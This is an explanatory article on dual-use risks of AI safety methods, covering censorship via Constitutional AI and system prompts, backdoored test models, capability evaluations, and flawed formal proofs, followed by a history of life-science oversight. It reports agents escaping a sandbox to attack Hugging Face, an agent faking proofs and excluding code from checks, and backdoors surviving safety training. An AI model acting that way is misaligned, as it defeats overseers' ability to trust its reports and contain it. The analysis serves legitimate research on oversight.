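# Norms for Dual-Use Technical Methods in AI Safety Research

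## What dual use means for AI safety methods

Much AI safety research develops methods for preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including ways to shape what a system does, look inside it, test it before release or prove something about it. Such methods can also serve people with other aims, a property ethicists call dual use. For example, the procedure that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre that a government wants its citizens to forget. Life scientists have argued for more than twenty years about what researchers should do when their work is dual-use, and some AI safety researchers now ask the same question about their own work.

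### How training sets a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that generates text using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm changes the weights slightly each time the output misses its target, and the errors shrink over many rounds.

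The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect text from across the internet and filter it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answer they would pick. The preference model's scores then serve as the reward. Developers often add filters around the finished model to block certain inputs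 or outputs, and a system prompt containing standing instructions that users do not see.

Alignment research works mostly on these stages. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give the usual narrow definition, on which a system is aligned if it "tries to do what its designers/users want it to do". They separate this technical question from the ethical question of which goals a system ought to have.

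Interpretability researchers can study the inside of a model by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text) to infer what information they carry. A related technique, representation engineering, inserts chosen patterns into the activations to change the model's output, for example to make it more honest or less honest.

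Safety evaluation tests what a model can and will do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon or how easily a user can get around its safeguards.

### One procedure, two purposes

The running example is the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), developed at the AI company Anthropic to train a harmless assistant with hardly any human labelling of harm. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out bad answers. When one prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model complied. The researchers then used fixed instructions to have the model identify what was harmful or illegal in its answer and rewrite the answer without those faults. They repeated this with principles drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution", and fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites.

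Next, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices were used to train the preference model, whose scores then served as the reward for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness, but for harmlessness, about ten sentences of plain English replaced the tens of thousands of human labels usually needed. Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo it.

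Now suppose someone changes the list. Under the new principle, the model must look for any mention of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the prompts are about Chinese history instead of wifi. Every later step runs as before. The model criticises its accurate answer, rewrites it as a refusal, and learns to prefer refusals. The change takes a few sentences and a new file of prompts. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) calls alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" for this reason. It discusses refusals about bomb-making alongside withheld history, and cites chatbots already on the market that refuse to discuss the massacre.

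Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its objections. That would hinder a censor, because an explanation draws attention to the forbidden topic. But others who use the method can drop that aim.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the point in general terms, using A for the group whose goals the system follows. Any part of A can use the system for its own benefit, and there is no limit to how badly the system may frustrate the aims of people outside A, because it gives those aims no weight. In the massacre case, A is the developer or the state behind it, and the users are outside A. They acknowledge a gap in the argument. If A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it to wrong. The definition of alignment therefore cannot by itself show that better alignment brings more misuse. Whether it does depends on the technique and who holds it. They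 are writing about a hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task, though they think a milder form of the same tradeoff may exist today.

All alignment suppresses or alters some output, so a critic also has to say which uses count as misuse. Ball and Hackemann offer two tests. A use counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. Hiding the massacre is misuse by the first test and probably by the second. Refusing to give bomb-making instructions seems to be misuse by neither. Many cases between these two, such as hate speech, are disputed, and Ball and Hackemann concede that any judgement about them will reflect the culture of the person making it.

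### Dual use and information hazards

*Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) traces the term "dual use" to export control, where it marked civilian goods that an army could also use. European Union law still defines it that way. A respondent in *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 exchange of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, dates another sense to the years after 2001, when Australian researchers had accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus. This newer sense contrasts benign uses with malign ones. Malign uses need not be military. A drug that treats traumatised soldiers has a benign military use, and a company that slants its chatbot for private gain is putting a civilian technology to malign use.

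The newer sense of "dual-use" is the useful one for AI safety methods. Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. Almost anything can, so many definitions add a threshold. The chapter *Concept of Dual Use* compares three definitions and favours one that requires harm by weapons or harm on a large scale. The 2024 US policy on "dual-use research of concern", the life-sciences category for the most worrying work, covered results that someone could misapply to threaten public health, crops, the environment or national security (as reproduced in the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*). A model that hides a massacre would fall outside that list, and it would meet the chapter's definition only if mass deception counts as large-scale harm. If AI safety adopted biology's threshold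 unchanged, it could therefore miss one of its own central cases.

Hähnel also asks where dual use lies. "Determinists" locate it in the object, "intentionalists" in the user's purpose, and "social contextualists" in the setting; he sides with the contextualists but borrows from the others. His position seems right for Constitutional AI. The method itself has a relevant property, since it lets people steer a model with little effort, but the danger depends mainly on who writes the principles and who can check them.

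A related idea is the information hazard, which Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His typology includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; idea hazards, where a general idea or a demonstration that something can work is enough for a capable developer; and attention hazards, where someone points to a potent possibility that was already public. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI safety. A collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards could be a data hazard, and training a model from a written list of rules could be an idea hazard. Ball and Hackemann's comparison of alignment techniques by cost, expertise and ease of change could be an attention hazard because it draws attention to a censor's options, though they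 wrote it as a warning. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to backfire because adversaries infer that the information is valuable.

### Three forms of misuse

The concept of an information hazard covers only some of the ways a safety method can do harm, because it applies only to true information that spreads.

The term "dual use" fits *misuse through release* well. In these cases, someone causes harm with a method they obtained because its inventors published or shared it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote Bai and colleagues as acknowledging that Constitutional AI makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". What an outsider can do with a method depends on their access to a model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires an interface that permits fine-tuning, and editing its activations requires access to its internals.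 If a developer publishes the model's weights, everyone gets the same access as its designers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

*Insider misuse* is harm done by people who already have the method, such as a developer who trains a model to serve a concealed interest, so it requires no publication. Ball and Hackemann name two kinds of actor that could do this at scale: the companies that train large models, and states, which can compel those companies by law. The insiders can also change, as in Bostrom's example of a government database that citizens might accept from the government that builds it but fear in the hands of a later one. A laboratory that trusts its own motives is in a similar position, since its tools may outlast its current management.

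*False assurance* is a test result or proof that someone presents as showing more safety than it does. It can begin as an honest mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. Sometimes the model trained on the test questions. Models also now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often, so tests may miss a dangerous capability. The mistake becomes misuse when a developer knows of such a flaw and publishes the score without mentioning it. In the running example, the developer might advertise the model's high marks on a history test without mentioning that the test has no questions about 1989.

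False assurance can also contribute to the other forms. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that alignment techniques that work, but not reliably enough, could create a false sense of safety, and that the resulting carelessness could help wrongdoers inside or outside a laboratory. They mention this case but set it aside.

### Why outsiders may not notice

A student might ask a chatbot about a massacre and read that it cannot help with that topic. Someone may have written a principle to produce this answer, but the student cannot rule out several more ordinary explanations.

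A model's refusal to discuss a massacre could have several causes, and the refusal would look the same in each case. The training text may have contained little on the subject. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models withheld information when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had already shaped the available text. This can happen without the developers intending it. The model may also be overcautious. Bai and colleagues say that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions because the workers who rated its answers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. A crude filter against violent content might also react to the word "massacre".

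A slanted answer is even harder to catch, because it contains no refusal that would make a reader suspicious. Only readers who already know the subject could spot the slant.

The developer holds the evidence that would decide the matter: the training data, the principles, the system prompt and the results of internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. The report accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify this. Disclosure would not always be enough either. Bai and colleagues observe that human preference labels often stay private, and that even public ones reveal little about the aims of training because nobody can take in the combined effect of so many. They offered their short list of principles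 partly as a remedy. This is an improvement, but readers of a published constitution still have to trust that the company trained on those principles and no others.

### The opposite effects of secrecy

If a laboratory keeps a method secret, fewer outsiders can misuse it, which is a good reason for secrecy when the method is dangerous and hard to reinvent. But secrecy doesn't stop insiders, who already have the method, and it excludes people who might have noticed their misuse. It also keeps critics from finding the flaws in a weak safety test, which can lead to false assurance. A norm designed only to reduce the danger of publication will therefore tend to make insider misuse and false assurance worse.

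Most of Bostrom's essay catalogues the harm that true information can do, but he also remarks that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that many insiders drew their power chiefly from access to secrets. "Secrecy breeds corruption," Bostrom writes. He thinks it is not easy to say whether society should restrain some inquiry or remain committed to openness.

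Developers could sometimes avoid the dual-use problem by withholding a method but publishing the record of its use. For example, a company could keep quiet about how it trains refusals and still show outsiders which topics its models refuse. Often, though, the same document is useful to both outside reviewers and attackers. A set of test questions about weapons lets an outsider judge how thoroughly the developer checked, but it also shows a would-be attacker where to look. Once public, the questions may also turn up in later training data and make the test unreliable. These are sound reasons to withhold such material, but a dishonest laboratory can cite them too.

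### Norms, laws and who sets them

A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. The group enforces it by withholding things such as publication, money, employment or good standing. A law, by contrast, binds everyone in a state's jurisdiction, and the state enforces it.

Several groups can set norms for safety methods. Researchers decide what to work on and what to publish. Laboratories write their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. This effort remains largely voluntary. Conferences control publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning asks authors for a statement on the impact of their work, although Ball and Hackemann complain that its guidelines accept a stock sentence in many cases. Nobody needs a licence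 to train a model, whereas professional bodies in medicine and engineering can discipline their members.

Funders come closest to making law. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. Federally funded scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. A similar rule would suit AI poorly because the companies that train the leading models pay for much of their own research, so a condition on public grants would miss many of the insiders with the most power to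 misuse a method.

Laws apply more widely than professional norms, but the two can conflict. Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to accord with "socialist core values". An engineer in China who declined to train a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would be following a professional norm but going against the law.

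## How safety methods can be misused

An engineer ordered to make a chatbot avoid discussing the 1989 protests could do so in several ways. Ball and Hackemann compare three stages at which a developer can control a model's output: filtering the text it learns from, training it afterwards, and controlling it while it runs. They rate each stage by what a misuser would need and how deeply the intervention would change the model.

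| | Data filtering | Preference and guideline training | System prompts and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

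These ratings are Ball and Hackemann's judgements and do not come from an experiment. Broadly, deeper changes cost more.

### Data filtering

The simplest filters for training text block listed websites or count forbidden words. More complex ones use a trained classifier to judge each document. A word list is enough to remove text about a named event, while a classifier can also remove text that expresses a particular viewpoint. The trained model cannot provide the removed information unless someone adds it through further training or in the conversation.

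Ball and Hackemann's evidence from China comes from press reports. According to a 2024 Financial Times article they cite, Chinese AI companies start by removing "problematic" information from their training text and building a list of forbidden keywords. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training. In 2023, the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

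Only an organisation that trains large models from scratch, or a state that can direct such an organisation, can misuse filtering in this way. To an outsider, the model just seems to know little about a subject. Comparing its answers with those of foreign models may expose the gap, unless state censorship of the public web has shaped those models too.

### Preference and guideline training

The earlier example of Constitutional AI showed how a censor could change a model by rewriting a list of principles. Training from human ratings can be controlled less obviously, because the developer chooses the raters, briefs them and decides which answers they compare. It can hire people who share its politics and train the model on their sincere preferences. Written guidelines are still easier to change, and Ball and Hackemann say the same of Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a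 model to reason about written policies before it answers.

China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Companies also have to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, and about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In May 2024 the regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines including Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy.

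Ordinary safety testing also uses question banks and sets of prompts to refuse, so an inspector would learn little from checking only whether a company had them and would have to read the prompts. Under Ball and Hackemann's human-rights test, the prompts that forbid criticism of the ruling party count as misuse because they restrict access to information and political expression.

Refusal training is easier to undo than filtering. Ball and Hackemann note that further training can remove its effects and that cleverly worded prompts can get around them. If a company publishes the weights, outsiders may therefore be able to recover what the model learned before refusal training. Without the weights, they can only count refusals and try such prompts.

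### System prompts and output classifiers

Changing a system prompt takes no training and almost no computing power. Ball and Hackemann's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Drawing on press reports, they write that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that Grok's tone soon shifted. Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The shifts apparently came from changes to the system prompt.

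One of the new instructions told Grok to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then produced antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and denied Holocaust death tolls. Ball and Hackemann treat the case as a private owner's use of alignment to promote his own agenda. That would meet their second test, since users could neither see nor contest the decision. The case became public partly because the results were so extreme. A more careful operator might change the answers to a few questions without attracting attention, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how often this happens.

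The classifiers that filter a model's inputs and outputs can also be used for censorship. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann infer that a filter caught the finished text. Users rarely get such clear evidence of censorship. Here the first answer showed that the model could discuss the subject, but if the filter had acted before the text appeared on screen, the journalists would have seen only an ordinary refusal. Making classifiers more accurate for safety also improves censorship, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal it.

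### Interpretability

Representation engineering can make a model less honest in general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite work on more precise changes, which locate and edit individual facts inside a model. A developer could use such editing to correct an outdated fact or to make the model understate the death toll of a massacre. Users would see a fluent answer with no sign of the edit. Only the developer could make these edits, unless the weights were public or stolen.

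Someone could also use a probe for surveillance. The method that trains a probe to detect when a user is planning an attack could, with different training examples, produce one that detects when a user is planning a protest. The probe need not affect the conversation, so the user would not notice it.

Interpretability can also cause harm without anyone misusing it. Suppose a researcher studies why a model loses track of long documents, hoping to predict when it will fail. Engineers may use the explanation to fix the weakness, which makes models more capable, including those built by developers who take few precautions. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to withhold such findings. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much such findings improve models, since companies have little reason to announce which insight led to a better product.

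### Deliberately misaligned test models

Researchers need a dangerous model with a known fault to test whether a safety method can catch one. They sometimes make one by training in a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model from normal to harmful behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite one such experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour survived later safety training.

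This result gives developers a reason not to rely on safety training to remove a fault they have not found, but a dishonest developer could also learn from it that a planted fault might last. For example, a company could train a chatbot to discuss politics neutrally until an election campaign begins and then to favour one party. Anyone able to train or fine-tune a model could attempt this, and a published test model would give them a working example to study.

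A product with a backdoor would look normal to outsiders until the trigger appeared. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that, in the extreme case, a backdoor could be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger. Experiments with planted aims measure how well auditors can find them in easier cases.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

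Dangerous-capability evaluations try to measure the most help a model could give with, say, a cyberattack. Testers may therefore switch off the safeguards and give the model tools and repeated attempts. An attacker would want both the test questions and the setup that gets the best performance from the model. A developer could also use the score as a reward in training.

Running models without their safeguards can be dangerous even when nobody misuses them, as an accident in July 2026 showed. Kang and Kim (2026) summarise OpenAI's account of it in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. The company was running agents, models that take actions on their own, on hacking tasks with the production safeguards off. The agents escaped their isolated environment, which OpenAI had tested beforehand, through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging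 Face.

An evaluation can also give false assurance. One common design compares people who plan an attack using only the internet with people who also have a language model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two such studies from 2024 that found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. They also cite company documents from 2025 with evidence that newer models do help. A developer who quoted the older studies as evidence that a newer model is safe would mislead readers, even though the results are real.

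A model may also score low because the testers made little effort, for instance by giving it too few attempts. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testing was inadequate.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Kang and Kim explain that the claim "this program has no exploit" is about every possible input, so one successful attack refutes it, but no finite list of passed tests can establish it. A mathematical proof can establish it because the proof covers every input at once. In formal verification, people write a precise requirement, called a specification, and a program checks every step of a proof that the system meets it.

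Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to advanced AI. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification, so if either is wrong, a system with a valid proof can still be unsafe.

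Both are hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. Their guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis the post cites, computing and software failures account for about 20 per cent of the total risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

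### A valid proof that misleads

An invented example shows how someone could exploit this gap. An AI system controls the chlorine in a town's water, and the legal limit is 4 milligrams per litre. The system reads a sensor every hour. If the reading is below 3.8, it adds enough chlorine to reach 3.8; otherwise it adds none. The company wants to prove that the true level never exceeds 4.

Call the true level $x$ and the sensor reading $s$. The proof assumes that the level starts at or below 4, that chlorine only decays between doses, and that the sensor never reads more than 0.2 too low, so $x - s \le 0.2$. When the system adds chlorine, the new level is at most

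$$x + (3.8 - s) = 3.8 + (x - s) \le 3.8 + 0.2 = 4.$$

When it adds none, the level cannot rise. The level therefore stays at or below 4 in the first hour, and by the same reasoning in every later hour.

The mathematics is correct, but the company puts the sensor assumption in an appendix on measurement conventions. Its maintenance staff know that dirt can make the sensor read 1.0 too low, in which case the level can reach 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8. The company still advertises the system as "mathematically proven" never to exceed the limit, and anyone who reruns the proof checker will get the same approval.

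Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a more honest claim. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps should stay safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Suppose the sensor assumption fails with a probability of at most one in a thousand per hour. Over the 720 hours of a 30-day month, the formula gives $0.999^{720}$, or about 0.49, so the company could claim only that the water has at least a 49 per cent chance of staying within the limit all month. The real chance may be much higher, because a dirty sensor does not always lead to an overdose. If the hourly probability were at most one in a million, the guaranteed minimum would rise to about 99.93 per cent. The value of the proof depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, which has to come from maintenance records.

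Relying on assumptions is normal. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can repair software with machine-checked proofs, notes that even a verified compiler is sound only under certain assumptions, which its developers state openly. The company is at fault because it hides an assumption it has reason to doubt.

Outsiders could find the sensor assumption if they had the whole proof. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) describes audits that trace which assumptions a proof used, and recommends reviewing those that the project will not verify and testing them where possible. Such an audit would find the sensor assumption, but the auditor would need the maintenance logs to learn that it was false.

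### Other ways a proof can go wrong

If a proof fails shortly before release, a developer can also weaken the specification until the proof passes, for instance by replacing "the level never exceeds 4" with "the daily average never exceeds 4". *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on managing software flaws, warns that this is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement. It recommends that organisations review changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

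Mistakes of this kind also happen without dishonesty. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp describes using AI agents to write security software and prove claims about it. The proof tool accepted all 49,280 claims it had to check, yet the software had contained real defects. In one case, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent one.

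In an earlier case, an agent could not prove some claims, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned this. The agent then excluded parts of the code from checking instead. He could not ban that outright because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, must be excluded. An outsider told only that "all proofs passed" would have missed both.

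The checker itself may have a flaw. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed a bug that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one (Lean, 2026). A notice published by Openwall (2026) describes a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, that Lean had accepted. According to the notice, any companies that had used Lean to certify safety-critical software would have to recheck the affected proofs. A second, independent checker helps, although the Lean developers note that a forger might exploit separate bugs in both.

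Some researchers doubt that proofs will ever cover the most serious AI risks. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter replied that supporters had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer when the developer publishes the model, but the water company had also made its assumption explicit, in a place where few people would look.

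### Does better alignment increase the risk of misuse?

Most of the training and control methods above make a model follow someone's wishes more closely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, with very capable AI, this could make one kind of catastrophe less likely and another more likely.

Alignment is meant to prevent a misaligned superhuman system from taking control from humanity, which it would have a reason to do because power and resources help with almost any goal. But a would-be dictator also needs alignment, because a plan to seize a country has many steps and a system with goals of its own would not carry them out reliably. Making a system better at following instructions therefore also makes it more useful to the dictator.

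Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a system aligned with everyone's interests might not stay that way, since its designers, or anyone who stole the weights, could use the same techniques to realign it with a smaller group. Some safety goals would make this easier. *Corrigibility*, for example, means that people can correct a system's goals after building it. This helps if the designers made a mistake, but it also lets a new owner redirect the system.

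The argument also applies to ordinary users. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model's answers more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users can often get around it. A very capable system might resist misuse if that were one of its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that customers want assistants that do as they are told. They add that developers may only partly succeed, producing a system that people can control well enough to misuse and that does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

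The argument seems stronger for designers than for users, because designers can retrain a system until it obeys. It is also stronger for long plans than for single harmful acts, which a poorly aligned system might still help with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and do not estimate how much either risk would change, so their argument gives a reason to expect a tradeoff but cannot establish whether more alignment research would make the world safer overall.

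Robustness research has been suggested as a possible solution, since it aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs without choosing what that behaviour should be. It would help prevent users from tricking a model into assisting with an attack, but it would also help a censor prevent them from tricking a model into discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann report the view that such tricks are a kind of "freedom insurance", comparable to the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Robustness may therefore reduce misuse by users but make it harder for them to escape misuse by insiders.

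### Replies to the worry about misuse

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that censors do not need alignment methods. A government can ban a model, and Western language models are already unavailable in China. This weakens the claim that alignment research makes censorship possible, especially where a crude word filter would do. But people can usually tell that a service is blocked, whereas a slanted answer may look complete. Alignment can also spread censorship to other countries. Training a separate version for each country is expensive, so a company that wants to enter a large, strictly censored market may apply that market's rules to all its users.

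The law restrains some actors. Independent courts in liberal democracies protect free speech, and the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act prohibit some forms of manipulation. But Ball and Hackemann argue that these laws work only where the state is willing and able to check what companies do, including foreign ones. The US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a model to censor, but its protection of free speech might also cover a private owner who slants a model. Where the state itself censors, its laws support the censorship.

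The strongest reason to continue alignment research is that unaligned systems do harm too. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports linking several suicides to chatbots with missing or faulty alignment, and they expect worse if systems act more autonomously and with less supervision. Some libertarians would still stop the research. They argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody asks Microsoft to inspect every document written in Word. The Word analogy fits a request for a political pamphlet better than an agent that can break into computers, as the July 2026 incident suggests.

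Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also reject the conclusion that research should stop. They write that even if alignment techniques always increased the risk of misuse, the techniques might be worth using if they reduced the risk of an AI takeover by more. They propose looking for methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system. They also want technical papers to include a short assessment of dual-use risks, and safety evaluations to cover misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal its weights, as well as by its users.

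## How the life sciences decide which research is of concern

Anyone who adopts Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's proposal for short dual-use assessments will need a way to tell which papers deserve a longer one. Biologists have worked on this problem for fifty years. Their method is to compare each project with a written definition and send only the projects that fit it to closer review. Officials have rewritten the definition several times, most recently in July 2026, and critics have called it both too narrow and too broad.

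### From Asilomar to the experiments of concern

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

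The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines on this model in 1976. They still apply, although the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them with rules for all biohazards and cut the paperwork for low-risk projects.

The Asilomar participants dealt mainly with accidents. They would have been among the first to fall ill if their precautions had failed, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. A developer who slants a chatbot for profit has no such reason.

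Deliberate misuse became the main worry after 2001, the year of the mousepox accident and of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. A committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that deserved review before anyone carried them out. Most of them survive in the policy that the US Government approved in July 2026:

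| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Make a microbe resist antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Make an agent resist prevention or treatment |
| Help a microbe evade detection | Help an agent evade detection (part of the item above) |
| Make a microbe more virulent | Enhance an agent's harmful consequences |
| Make it spread more easily | Increase its stability or its ability to spread |
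| Change which species it infects | Change which species or tissues it infects |
| Help turn an agent into a weapon | No separate item |
| No separate item | Make people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No separate item | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

The committee wanted local biosafety committees to screen research, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with only advisory powers.

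### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997. It can kill the people it infects, but it rarely spreads between people. Two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. They altered it until it spread this way between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. Fouchier announced his result in September 2011. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

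The government asked the advisory board to examine both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The following month 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments. Yandell notes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt ended up lasting a year, until January 2013.

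In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a group, mostly flu specialists, that favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revised text made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Board members also heard that health officials could use the mutations to recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Redaction was also impractical, because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. The Dutch government then required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

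The board gave opposite advice on the same experiments within about four months. Some of the change was justified because it came from better information about the virus. But the practical problem would have been the same in December, so nobody could have carried out the first recommendation well. The review also came so late that NIH had already paid for the work, the viruses existed, and the only remaining choice was how much to print.

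### Lists of agents and their gaps

On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). It required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. The policy covered a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and could be expected to produce one of seven effects. A second policy in 2014 extended the duty to universities and other institutions, which had to set up their own review bodies.

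A list of agents is easy to apply because scientists know which agents they work with, but it misses any dangerous agent that its writers didn't think to include. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses while it looked for a better rule. Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new or stronger traits. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, adopted the replacement rule in 2017, which ended the pause.

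The 2017 framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen with pandemic potential that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. It did not list species. HHS's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* explains that pathogens found in nature did not count, however dangerous. Funding agencies referred proposals they thought met the definition to a group of experts in HHS. The group's recommendation did not bind the agency, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

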